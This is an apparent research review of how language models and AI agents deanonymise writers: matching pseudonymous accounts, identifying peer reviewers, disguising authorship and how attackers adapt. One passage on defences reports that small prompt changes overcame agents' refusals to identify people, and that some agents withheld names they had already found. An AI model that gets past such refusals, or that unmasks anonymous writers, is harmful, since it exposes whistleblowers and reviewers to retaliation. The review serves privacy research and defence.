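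Desai and colleagues argue that a searcher can rely on the strongest model's confident answers. That holds for these texts, but the 87% accuracy of those answers depends on how many of the writers the model can recognize. In the test, about 22% of all answers were right with at least 25% confidence, and about 3% were wrong with at least that confidence. Suppose a searcher used Fable on people who had written little online, and it confidently named the right person for only 1% of them and the wrong person for 3%. Three out of four confident answers would then be wrong.

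Asking several times is not a reliable check either. The team gave Fable the Reddit comments five times, and it gave the same answer every time for 404 of them, but 94 of those answers were wrong and 310 were right.

Other models' stated confidence is a much worse guide to whether their answers are right. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave at least 25% confidence to 72% of its answers on the public texts, and only 7% of those were right. An employer who pasted an anonymous complaint into it would usually get a wrong name, given with some confidence, and could punish someone who had nothing to do with the complaint.

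AI companies could reduce this harm by having models decline such requests. Fable gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through the interface for software developers and for 323 through Claude Code. The difference was larger when the researchers asked only which Reddit user had written a comment. Fable then named someone for 296 of 500 comments through the developer interface and 34 of 500 through Claude Code. When it refused, it most often cited the risk of accusing the wrong person. Refusals protect people only from searchers whose model and interface refuse, and anyone can pay to use the developer interface.

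### The debate over anonymous peer review

Journals and conferences usually keep reviewers anonymous so they can criticise papers without fear of retaliation. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Weinberg quotes, doubts that this can last. She argues that few people are qualified to review any given paper and that their stylistic tics are enough to tell them apart confidently. She is more cautious about anonymous writing in general, saying that anonymity is eroding but not yet for everyone.

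The evidence supports Piper on the small pool, given how much a list of names helped Fable. It supports her less well on style, because reviewers' expertise and citations also reveal who they are, and Fable still misidentified or failed to identify the reviewer for almost a quarter of the ICML reviews when it had the list. But an author who wants to know which of three reviewers recommended rejection may not need certainty, since a strong suspicion is enough to bias a hiring decision or hurt a grant application.

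Weinberg does not expect many more reviewers to start signing their reviews, since mostly senior people with secure jobs can safely do so. He also does not think academics would be content to trust authors and grant judges not to look up who wrote an unsigned text. He asks whether more disciplines will adopt alternatives to peer review or hand the reviewing to AI.

A commenter on the post replied that blind review in philosophy already depends partly on honour. Reviewers could often find out who wrote a paper, because authors present their work at conferences and post drafts online, but many choose not to out of respect for the system. Authors in other fields can be identified too. Desai and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which Hill and Provost identified 40–45% of authors from a paper's citations alone, long before language models could help.

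But the commenter was writing about reviewers who might look up authors. The new risk is mainly that authors will identify reviewers, and an author whose paper was rejected has a stronger motive to look. Until now that author would have needed inside information, or samples of each suspect's writing and some skill with software. With a chatbot the search takes a minute and leaves no trace a journal could detect, so authors would be much more tempted to break an honour system.

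Journals could paraphrase every review before sending it to the authors, though editors would have to check that the reviewer's meaning had not changed. Reviewers could protect themselves further by having an assistant write the whole review, but some conferences forbid this, and the authors would no longer get the judgement of the person the editor chose.

Authors might not get worse reviews from an AI. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors compared AI-written reviews with those of well-paid human experts, without knowing which were which, and preferred the AI-written ones in the large majority of cases. The papers under review came from quantitative social science, as Weinberg notes, and philosophy may be different. A rejected author can't damage an AI reviewer's career,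 but an editor who relied on one would still have to sign the rejection.

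## Matching pseudonymous accounts by what people say

Few people who post under a pseudonym are well enough known for a model to name them from memory. But over a few hundred comments, most of them mention a city, a job, a hobby or an illness, and a patient investigator could identify them from these details. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to do this. In one test with 10,000 candidates, the models found about two-thirds of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. The models rely mainly on facts, so uniform prose may do little to stop them.

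### How the matching works

One test tried to match LinkedIn profiles, where people list their jobs under their real names, to accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News. They had a model strip names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then tried to find each person among about 89,000 active Hacker News users.

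A language model briefly summarizes the person's life from an account's posts, and also summarizes the LinkedIn profile. An embedding model places summaries with similar meanings close together, much as LUAR does for style. Software then picks the 100 Hacker News accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile. A cheap model chooses the likeliest of these or rejects them all, and a stronger model checks the chosen pair and gives a confidence score. The searcher keeps only the matches above a chosen score, and the researchers report recall at a fixed precision.

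For comparison, the researchers adapted the method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used in 2008 to identify Netflix subscribers from supposedly anonymous film ratings. Their version described each person by 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and gave rare ones more weight. At 90% precision, it found 0.1% of the accounts. Comparing the summaries found 26%, and having the models reason about the 100 closest candidates raised that to about 55%.

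### Split accounts on Reddit

Few people link their own accounts, so for two other tests the researchers split Reddit accounts in two and tried to match the halves. One test covered 9,781 people who in 2024 posted in r/movies, the main film forum, and in at least one of five smaller film forums. A model reduced each half to a list of films, with a date and an estimated rating for each.

The other test split each person's comment history into earlier and later parts and discarded the year between them, as if someone had abandoned one account and later opened another. The summaries listed lasting traits such as home town, profession, pets and hobbies. A model picked the best of the 15 closest candidates, and a smaller model then compared the proposed matches two at a time to rank them by plausibility.

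| Test | People to match | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit history split in time | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The Hacker News test was easier with fewer candidates. At 90% precision, recall was 90.0% with 10 candidates, 68.3% with 1,000, 63.2% with 10,000 and 55.2% with 89,000, an average fall of about nine points for every tenfold increase. If that trend continued, the method would still find about 45% of accounts among a million candidates, but nobody has run a test that large.

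The amount of text mattered more than the number of candidates. In the film test, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both halves, 23.2% for those with five to nine, and 48.1% for those with ten or more. Nearly half the people in the test had only one such film, which explains the low overall figure. The people in the time-split test had written at least 100 comments on each side of the gap.

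### Agents that search the web

An AI agent that can search the web can sometimes identify people without a database of candidates. Lermen and colleagues also gave such an agent summaries of Hacker News accounts, without direct identifiers, and asked it who each person was. It named 226 of 338 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to guess the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On Reddit, the agent named 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had posted about their careers in software. The researchers think many of the career posts were too generic to identify anyone.

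Those people had all revealed who they were elsewhere. To test the agent on people who had not, the researchers used Anthropic Interviewer, a collection of interviews about AI at work. An AI system conducted the interviews, and Anthropic published them with identifying details partly removed. Of the 125 scientists interviewed, 33 had talked about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine correct after comparing the interviews with academic profiles. They could not confirm the names with the scientists, so the true number is uncertain.

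### What uniform prose would change

The matching method already removes most of the style from people's writing. In the time-split test, the researchers told the summarising model to list facts as short tags and to skip traits such as sarcasm or swearing, which are too common to help identify anyone. Every account was therefore in the same format before the search began, and the method still rejoined two-thirds of them. AI rewriting could therefore hinder the first step only by changing which facts the posts contain.

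AI writing assistance might make this kind of matching somewhat harder. An assistant asked to make a post concise could cut an aside about a spouse or a rare breed of dog. It could also soften opinions, which would matter most in the film test, where a model estimated ratings from how warmly people wrote. In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a chatbot were much more likely to write essays that took no side. But a rewrite that preserves the meaning would still include jobs, places and dates.

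The search step compares meanings, which rewriting mostly preserves. The reasoning step looks for combinations of details that two people would be unlikely to share by chance. The paper gives an invented example in which two accounts praise the same actor in the same rooftop fight and mention the neon lighting. Rephrasing both comments would keep those details. If a rewrite lost some details, the checking model would probably give lower scores, so a careful searcher would find fewer people but make few extra mistakes.

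This is an inference from how the method works. Lermen and colleagues did not test their matching on accounts rewritten with an assistant, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, rewrote up to 32 posts from each of 250 Reddit users and 250 bloggers, but they measured the protection with programs for authorship attribution and verification, so their results can't show whether the remaining facts would still link the accounts.

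### Interviews that a model wrote

The best evidence on uniform prose comes from interviews written by a language model. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives. They gathered facts from the web pages these people had linked to and had GPT-5.4-mini write an interview with each person about using AI at work. They then removed names and other direct identifiers, asked AI agents to name the interviewee, and blocked search results from r/IAmA.

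The five best of 15 agent set-ups each identified between 47% and 48% of the people from facts about their careers. Writing style could not have helped, because one model wrote every interview and the real people contributed no wording.

The result probably exaggerates the risk to someone who polishes a post with an assistant. Everyone in the collection had public web pages, and GPT-5.4-mini worked from a list of facts about each person, about half of which appeared in the interview. A person writing about a sensitive subject would choose what to mention. Some of the success also came from memory, since three of the models named 15–28% of the people without searching.

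### Removing the facts

If people can be identified from the facts they mention, the obvious defence is to remove those facts or make them vaguer. Wen and Li tried several ways of doing this on 143 interviews in which at least one agent had named the subject. The table shows the average success of 12 agent set-ups.

| Change to the interviews | Characters changed | Average success |
|---|---|---|
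| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Software masked names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Blanking passages that a trained model flagged as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

The averages include some weak models. Kimi K3, an open model and one of the strongest attackers, identified 97.2% of the people from the unchanged interviews, 65.0% after masking and paraphrasing, and 56.6% after the researchers inserted false facts. Several models detected that the false facts contradicted the rest of the interview and treated them as transcription errors. Wen and Li also warn that sending a searcher to the wrong person moves the harm to that person. The paraphrasing was much lighter than a full rewrite by an assistant, so the table doesn't show how much a full rewrite would protect anyone.

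Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured how much usefulness is lost through such protection. They used 53 of the 1,250 Anthropic interviews, which an agent had already matched to either one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. They anonymised each interview in several ways and had three AI agents try to identify the interviewees again. To measure usefulness, they paired facts about who each person was with facts about how that person used AI, and counted how many pairs a model could still recover.

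| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software that masks names | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One detailed request to a model, asking it to keep the rest intact | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One short request to a model | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting until a model can no longer guess personal traits | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
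| Random replacement of words, at the strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA starts with an agent that searches the web to learn which details could identify the person. A model then rewrites the interview repeatedly to hide those details, and AURA compares the result with the original to find the passages that changed. A model writes several replacements for only those passages, and AURA picks the version that reveals least. An experienced chef who trained at a named cookery school might become an "experienced professional with deep domain expertise". AURA kept about 97% of the facts about how people used AI but only 70–75% of the facts about who they were.

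That loss may be acceptable to a researcher publishing interviews, but identifying details can be the point of a post. People asking for advice about a rare disease need to name it, and an employee reporting a fault in a machine must say which machine. A vaguer version would be safer but might get no useful answer.

A chatbot that was simply asked to anonymise texts added false information to half of the 16 passages that people checked. All the prompts tested asked for anonymity, so an ordinary request to improve a post would probably protect its author less.

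*RAT-Bench* (2026) similarly finds that even the best anonymising tools leave people at risk of being identified when a text contains indirect clues to who they are, though tools built on language models balance privacy and usefulness better than older ones. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) describes a cruder threat, in which someone searches for runs of words that a de-identified text shares with its original. Plain rewriting by a small language model blocked only 40–50% of these searches, but telling the model which phrases to change blocked nearly all of them.

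### Who was tested

The Hacker News test in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* used people who had linked their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to be careful about what they posted. Removing the links afterwards doesn't make their comments resemble those of someone who is hiding. The split Reddit accounts each belonged to one person using one username, who had no reason to keep the halves apart. The time-split test also excluded anyone with fewer than 200 comments or less than three years of activity, so it covered only talkative users. A commenter on the researchers' post about the paper raised the Hacker News problem, and another replied that the redacted Anthropic interviews were the closest to a proper test. Wen and Li later ran agents on all 1,250 of those interviews, most of them with ordinary workers, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

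Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for ordinary accounts, but argue that a searcher would not make wrong guesses more often. Even if that is true, precision falls when fewer of the people being searched for have an account to find. The researchers express this as

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of people who have a matching account, R is the recall, W is the share of those people whom the searcher matches to the wrong account, and F is the share of people without a matching account for whom the searcher proposes one anyway. In the main tests π is 1, because everyone has a match.

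The researchers estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, they could find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That would require a false-match rate of about one in a million, but they measured the rate on only 5,000 people. The estimate depends on a cut-off that happened to produce no false matches in that test, and a single one would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a test of that size could still easily produce no false matches, but only about 8% of the proposed matches would be right.

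Memory may have helped too, since the models had probably seen Hacker News and Reddit in training. Lermen and colleagues point out that longer reasoning improved the results, which memory alone would not explain. But Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning also helps models recall people they know only slightly.

For people who are already careful, the change may be small. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026) described the method as automated detective work and suggested that it newly puts at risk people whom nobody would have paid an investigator to find. Daniel Paleka, one of the paper's two lead authors, similarly said in CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* that nobody can now count on others being unwilling to spend hours or days identifying them. In the same article, Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic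 Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that using one account for a long time makes it easier to link.

### Defences

Lermen and colleagues think platforms can do most in the short term by restricting access to data, such as by limiting how many posts a program can download, detecting automated collection and restricting bulk exports. This would make it harder to build a pool of 89,000 candidates. It would not help much against an agent that reads one account and searches the open web, and it would not remove copies that people have already made, such as the public archives from which the researchers took their time-split Reddit comments.

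AI companies could have their models refuse to identify people, or monitor for attempts to do so. The researchers doubt that this would work well, because summarising profiles, computing embeddings and ranking candidates all look like ordinary work. Some agents refused their requests, but small changes to the prompt overcame the refusals, and nobody can monitor an open model that a searcher runs privately. When Wen and Li instructed agents not to identify interviewees, the average rate of successful identification fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but one model still named 58% of the people. In 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, its searches had already found it.

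Lermen suggests that users ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts. Joshua Swanson, a co-author of the paper, told the blogger wjamesau that people should use new accounts for truly sensitive questions. The film test supports this, since people who shared little were hard to match. But the time-split test simulated people starting new accounts, and the method matched most of the new accounts to the old ones. A new account protects someone best if they post little from it and don't repeat facts from the old one.

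A writer could also use a model to find the revealing details before posting. Wen and Li trained a small open model to do this on records of how the agents had identified people. It marked 2.7% of the text as risky, down from 8.2% before training, and found about half of the passages that a more thorough analysis had flagged, so a writer relying on it would still miss many identifying details. A model of that size can run on a good home computer, so the writer wouldn't have to send the draft to an AI company.

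## Deliberate disguise and the attackers who adapt to it

A writer whose employer has their old emails needs to hide the style of a post as well as the revealing facts in it. An ordinary assistant hides style only as a side effect of polishing the prose. Obfuscation hides it on purpose, and impersonation also makes a text look like a particular other person's work. Researchers call anyone who tries to see through a disguise, including a detective, an attacker. In several recent tests, attackers did little better than guessing after a language model rewrote the text. But those attackers had prepared only for undisguised text, and an attacker who expects a disguise can prepare for it.

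### How disguises work

The simplest method of disguise, which takes no technical skill, is to ask a chatbot to paraphrase the text, with or without asking it to change the style.

Round-trip translation, an older technique, translates a text into another language and back. Haining Wang, whose 2025 dissertation recounts the Glassdoor lawsuit, imagined Machine Zone comparing the review with its employees' writing, and used 17 real writers as stand-ins for the staff. A program that counted function words ranked the true author first. After round-trip translation through German, the program ranked that author third, so a company that questioned its top three suspects would still have found the right person. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) ranked translation last of the four techniques it compared, which included imitation and obfuscation.

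A program that identifies authors can also help to hide them. Software can write several versions of a passage, use the program to score how closely each one resembles the author's known writing, and keep a version that scores low. Developers can also train a language model the same way, by rewarding rewrites that are hard to trace and still useful. *TAROT* (2024) trained a rewriter this way and judged usefulness by whether a classifier could still sort the rewritten texts correctly for an unrelated task.

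Another approach is to rewrite a text toward the average style of a group of similar writers. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes a method called SEAMS that does this for students' posts. The attacker had other posts by every student. SEAMS made the authors harder to trace, especially for LUAR, the strongest of the three attacking programs. But on posts from Stanford online courses and from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, all but one of the rewriting methods tested gave similar protection, so aiming for the group average added little there.

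The number of changes needed to disguise a text can look misleadingly small. Wang notes that in 2006 Kacmarcik and Gamon got standard programs to misidentify the author of Federalist Papers with changes equivalent to fourteen words per thousand. But they changed the word counts rather than the essays, so they never had to make edits that would read naturally.

### Hiding the author without ruining the text

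*JAMDEC* (2024) introduced an obfuscation method for small language models and set three requirements for the rewritten text. Analysis of it must not reveal the author, it must preserve the original content, and it must be grammatical and natural. Any one of these is easy to meet alone. For example, leaving a draft unedited preserves its content but does nothing to hide its author.

Ma and colleagues compared their own method, AAST, with several other tools, which failed in different ways. RUPTA, a chatbot-based anonymiser, sometimes kept the meaning better than AAST, but it left accounts much easier to trace as posts accumulated. JAMDEC moved further from the original wording but often repeated itself and lost the main point. KiP, a model trained by reinforcement learning to hide style, kept many details but stayed close to the writer's own phrasing and sometimes broke words into fragments.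 Even if the text is untraceable, a reader can tell from such fragments that somebody has tampered with it.

AAST kept the central events of the posts that the researchers read, such as the name of a disease or a loss of faith. Automatic scoring rated the tone of a rewritten post, positive or negative, the same as the original's in about 84% of cases. The tone of roughly one post in six therefore appeared to change, which could matter a good deal in the posts about financial hardship that Ma and colleagues used.

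### Haining Wang's test of chatbots as a defence

Wang's dissertation examined whether a writer without technical skill could rely on a chatbot for protection. It assumed the writer had already removed names and dates and would ask the chatbot only once. Three of the five chatbots were open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on the writer's own computer. The other two were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers run online.

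The texts came from two groups. The first was the 45 people Brennan and colleagues had recruited for their disguise experiment. Their test passages came from the same body of formal writing as the reference texts. The second was 21 people from the later replication by Wang, Juola and Riddell. These participants had described their neighbourhoods, a subject their reference texts did not cover. Each test passage was about 580 words long, and the attacker had an average of 7,000 to 8,000 words of each person's earlier writing.

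Wang used three attacking programs. One counted 512 function words, another used 552 features much like those in Brennan's experiment, and the third was RoBERTa, a neural network with about 125 million parameters, which Wang trained further to recognise the writers. On undisguised passages by the 45 people, the programs identified the right author 67%, 73% and 87% of the time. On the 21 neighbourhood descriptions, the rates were 29%, 29% and 19%. RoBERTa's accuracy fell furthest, probably because it had relied more on subject matter than on style.

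The table shows how often each program picked the right person out of 45 after each chatbot had done a plain paraphrase. Random guessing would succeed 2.2% of the time.

| Paraphrased by | Function words | 552 style features | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original passages) | 67% | 73% | 87% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 3% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4% | 5% | 1% |
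| Ministral, 8 billion parameters | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 41% | 56% |

The small models brought all three programs close to chance. The larger commercial ones protected people much less, which surprised Wang. One likely reason is that a more capable model follows an instruction to preserve meaning more closely, and so keeps more of the original phrasing and detail. A writer who uses the best available chatbot may therefore be poorly disguised. Wang also found that a simple request to write differently worked as well as anything more elaborate. Giving the model a persona or samples of someone else's prose often weakened the protection.

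Wang concluded that the rewrites kept their meaning and read naturally. The dissertation measured meaning by matching each word of the new text to the word closest in sense in the old one, and Wang also read the passages that scored lowest. In a pilot, the rewrites were fluent but often scored as low as 0.2 out of 1 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording, which is desirable in a disguise. But scores like these can miss a reversed opinion like the one in Claude Haiku's version of the student essay, and such an error in a whistleblower's letter could discredit it.

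RoBERTa's results raise another doubt. If it relied on subject matter, and the small models kept the subject, it should have recognised at least some of the authors. Either the paraphrases lost more detail than the scores suggest, or the unfamiliar style outweighed every other cue.

Wang's measurements favour the second explanation. Wang argues that a good disguise should leave the attacking program uncertain, with its probability spread evenly over all the candidates, rather than confidently wrong, because an attacker can exploit consistent errors. Wang measured this spread in bits, where an even spread over 45 people would give 5.49. On text paraphrased by the small models, RoBERTa's spread averaged about 1.5 bits, equivalent to an even split among about three people. RoBERTa was still favouring particular writers, but they were almost always the wrong ones.

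Averages over a group also conceal large differences between people. Shokri (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, looked at each author separately and found that rewriting hid one cluster of people well and another poorly. That fits the plateau in Malik and Awan's pooling test. If a method cuts identification to 10% on average, one person's risk may be well above or below 10%.

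### Attackers who disguise their own samples

Wang trained each attacking program once, on undisguised writing, and used it unchanged on the paraphrases. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) calls this a static attacker. An adaptive attacker first works out or guesses which tool the writer used. They then collect signed texts by every suspect, run them through the same tool, train a program on the results, and use it to test the unsigned text.

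Suppose one suspect uses 20 contractions per thousand words, another uses 10, and the tool halves everybody's rate. After rewriting, a letter by the first suspect has 10 per thousand, so a static attacker blames the second. An adaptive attacker has retrained on rewritten samples and expects 10 from the first suspect and 5 from the second, so he names the right person. Retraining would not help if the tool had removed every contraction.

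Attackers can undo most of the protection offered by older obfuscation tools by retraining. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) found that retrained attackers cut the effectiveness of existing tools from 20–30% to 5–10%. Attackers who guessed wrongly about which tool the writer had used, or whether the writer had used one at all, did less well but still at least matched an attacker who had not retrained. An attacker therefore loses little by assuming that a text has been disguised.

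Those tools predate today's chatbots, which change far more of a text, so the figures may not carry over. *TAROT* tested its rewriter against two retrained attackers, one trained on an equal mixture of original and disguised texts and the other on disguised texts only. Khan and colleagues found partial recovery in tests on only about ten people at a time. Nobody appears to have published a test of retrained attackers on the output of a leading commercial assistant. The near-chance figures in Wang's table also remain untested against retraining, and RoBERTa's confident errors suggest that an adaptive attacker might do considerably better.

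### Pooling an account's posts

An attacker can also wait for more text. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier Reddit experiment in which LUAR's chance of placing the right author in its top eight rose from 2% with one undisguised comment to 93% with sixteen. Tools that disguise each post separately do not address this, because the small traces that survive in each post add up.

AAST therefore chooses its rewrites with the whole account in mind. A model first reduces each post to a more general statement of its content and then writes several new versions. For each version *c*, the software calculates

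L(*c*) = α · S_own(*c*) − (1 − α) · S_crowd(*c*)

and prefers versions with a low L. S_own is the similarity between the set of posts that would include *c* and another set by the same person. S_crowd is the average similarity to the most similar sets by other people, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. A low score means that the account looks less like itself and more like its neighbours.

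When LUAR had a single Reddit post to work from, AAST reduced it to guessing. LUAR ranked the right account among the top eight of 250 candidates 2.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% by chance. With sixteen posts, AAST gave much less protection. The table gives results for the better of AAST's two versions on each measure. The score in the first row is the average of 100 divided by the rank of the right account, so a perfect attacker would score 100.

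| Sixteen posts pooled | Guessing | AAST | JAMDEC | KiP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, average of 100 ÷ rank | 2.4 | 39.8 | 54.7 | 92.7 |
| Blogs, right account in top eight | 3.2% | 61.4% | 83.6% | 94.0% |
| Reddit, verification (AUC) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Blogs, verification (AUC) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

AAST did better than its rivals, but an attacker with sixteen posts by the same blogger could still shortlist the right account more than half the time. Every post the attacker saw in this test had been rewritten with the tool, with no old unassisted emails for comparison, so the results mostly apply to someone trying to link two pseudonyms.

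Changing genre protected people much better. In another test, the attacker tried to match rewritten tweets to 500 journalists using their news articles, or rewritten articles using their tweets. With the stronger version of AAST, the right journalist was among the attacker's top eight guesses only 5–8% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance.

Tests that use LUAR favour AAST, because AAST uses LUAR in its own selection step. Ma and colleagues also ran older programs that count sequences of characters or words, which AAST had not used, and AAST still beat both rivals when they pooled sixteen posts. But they leave attackers that adapt more thoroughly to future work. They also warn that the term in the formula that rewards resemblance to the crowd could lead a searcher to a neighbour who had nothing to do with the text.

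### An agent that measures and reasons

Chatbots are unreliable judges of style when they compare two texts only by reading them, but they improve when software gives them measurements of the texts. Zhang and Zhang tested this with a GPT-4.1 agent that searched for journalists. With 500 articles by one suspect, the agent reached an F1 of 0.681 from reading alone and 0.827 with the measurements. When it had to choose among three suspects, the measurements raised its F1 from 0.198 to 0.595. Without them, and with only a few samples, it tended to conclude that any two formal news articles were in different styles. Extra samples helped up to about 300 articles per journalist.

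The same agent can also advise a writer, because after each analysis it explains which features pointed to the author. Zhang and Zhang turned those explanations into instructions for a rewrite. The table shows the results alongside the earlier figures for original and paraphrased articles.

| Defence | One suspect (F1) | Open search, author in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
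| Rewrite guided by the agent's analysis | 0.561 | 1.2% |

In the test with one suspect, half of the articles were by other people, so the researchers describe 0.561 as near random. Guidance thus protected journalists even from an employer who suspected only one person. But the same agent gave the guidance and attacked the rewritten articles, and an agent that relied on other clues might still find the author. An adaptive attacker would also rewrite the suspects' 500 articles in the same way before comparing them, which Zhang and Zhang did not have the agent do.

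Attackers are also learning to search larger pools of candidate texts. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Lirui Zhang and Huishuai Zhang (2026) first narrow the pool with a quick similarity search, then have a language model compare the remaining texts, and take a majority vote over several runs. On anonymised reviews, their method found texts by the same author among tens of thousands with accuracy well above chance. They tested it on undisguised text, so their results do not yet show how well it would handle obfuscation.

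### Passing as someone else

Murderers have tried to impersonate their victims in writing without software. In 2012, Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie on a trip around the world and then wrote to her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed how often she used semicolons, and he copied the habit. Forensic linguists detected the imitation because Debbie had used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

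A chatbot might catch details that Starbuck missed. Zeng and Nini tested this in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, using emails by 76 Enron employees, text messages by 46 people and tweets by 60. For each kind of writing, they chose one source text by someone outside the group and had GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of each member, using samples of that person's prose. Their four kinds of prompt ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which GPT-4o first wrote detailed instructions for itself. Because the source text was the same for every member of a group, only the imitation of style could affect the result.

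Six verification systems, three based on counting and three on neural networks, then tested whether the target had written the rewritten text. Each produced a likelihood ratio, which many forensic scientists use to report evidence. It measures how much more probable the findings are if the named person wrote the text than if someone else did. The established systems rejected the imitations. Some systems rejected them more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied and less predictable than a person's.

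Detecting a forgery clears the person it was meant to implicate but does not identify the forger. In a case like Starbuck's, investigators would still need a suspect and samples of that suspect's writing.

It is unclear whether stronger models would succeed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Zeng and Nini tested prompting alone because it is what most forgers could manage. Van Nuenen found that newer chatbots still make vocabulary more varied when asked only to improve a story, so that clue remains by default in better models. *Masks and Mimicry* (2025) did report the 78% success rate for more strategic impersonation, but that was the best result against one program, on fan fiction, while Zeng and Nini used six programs and calibrated them as a forensic expert would.

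Training may matter more than model size. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) disguised one chatbot's news summaries as another's. A small model trained for the task succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 39% for the best published rewriting method. A forger who trained a model on one person's emails and rewarded it for passing verification would therefore be harder for forensic linguists to catch than someone with a newer chatbot and a better prompt.

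Hiding is easier than impersonating because a disguised text only has to stop resembling its author, while a forged one has to resemble a particular stranger. *Masks and Mimicry* found that impersonation succeeded less often than obfuscation, which worked in up to 83% of attempts on one collection and 92% on another. Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025), in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, studied obfuscation, imitation and verification together over repeated rounds, and found that imitating the original author partly restored the style that obfuscation had removed. A writer who disguises a complaint and then has a personalised assistant tidy it up could undo the disguise in the same way.

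### The writer publishes once

A writer must choose a disguise before publication and cannot revise the copies that other people keep, so an attacker can try again whenever a better method appears, as happened with the conference reviewers of 2020.

Information theory does give the writer one firm guarantee. Let *A* be the author, *X* the draft and *Y* the published rewrite, and let I(*A*; *Y*) be the number of bits that *Y* carries about who *A* is. If the rewriting tool has no information about the author beyond the draft, then

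I(*A*; *Y*) ≤ I(*A*; *X*).

Rewriting can only remove information about the author, and no future program can extract more than the rewritten text *Y* contains. But an experiment measures only what one program extracted, which may be much less, so a fourth program could still succeed where three have done no better than chance.

The attacker can also add information from elsewhere. A suspect may publish more signed work, a leak may expose old emails, or the writer may keep posting under the same pseudonym. Someone who sends a single disguised letter faces only the first two risks.

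The choice of tool carries a similar long-term risk. Wang recommends running a small open model on the writer's own computer, the option that gave the best protection in the tests. But anyone can keep a copy of an open model, so an attacker ten years from now could run every suspect's old emails through the same one. A company may withdraw an online model, which would make the rewriting much harder to reproduce, but the company's records might still include the original draft and the account that submitted it.

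## Detectors and watermarks: the marks an assistant adds

An assistant that removes some of a writer's style leaves traces of its own. Detectors and watermarks can link a text to a tool, and the records of the company that runs the tool may identify the writer.

### Generated text and edited text

A model leaves different traces when it writes a text than when it revises one. Shan and colleagues collected about 5,000 human texts from Wikipedia, the how-to site WikiHow, arXiv and Reddit, and had eight open models generate about 40,000 texts of the same kinds. Three of those models also edited 1,000 of the human texts under 31 instructions, producing 273,420 edited versions. The researchers measured 14 features of every text, such as sentence length, share of punctuation and reading difficulty.

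Generated text stood out mainly on two of these. Its lexical diversity, the share of a text's words that are distinct, averaged two standard deviations above that of the human texts. Its entropy, which is higher when a text uses its vocabulary more evenly, averaged one standard deviation above. A simple classifier using all 14 numbers told generated from human text 91.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 99.1% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 79.5% for GPT-OSS 120B and about 80% for two commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini.

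Editing barely changed either measure. Shan and colleagues calculated the size of each effect as

d = average change ÷ standard deviation of the changes.

Lexical diversity rose slightly (d = 0.24) and entropy fell slightly (d = −0.28). The largest effect was on lexical density, the share of words that carry content (d = −3.10). Because the formula for d divides by the spread of the changes, a value that large means nearly every edited text lost density, even if each lost only a little.

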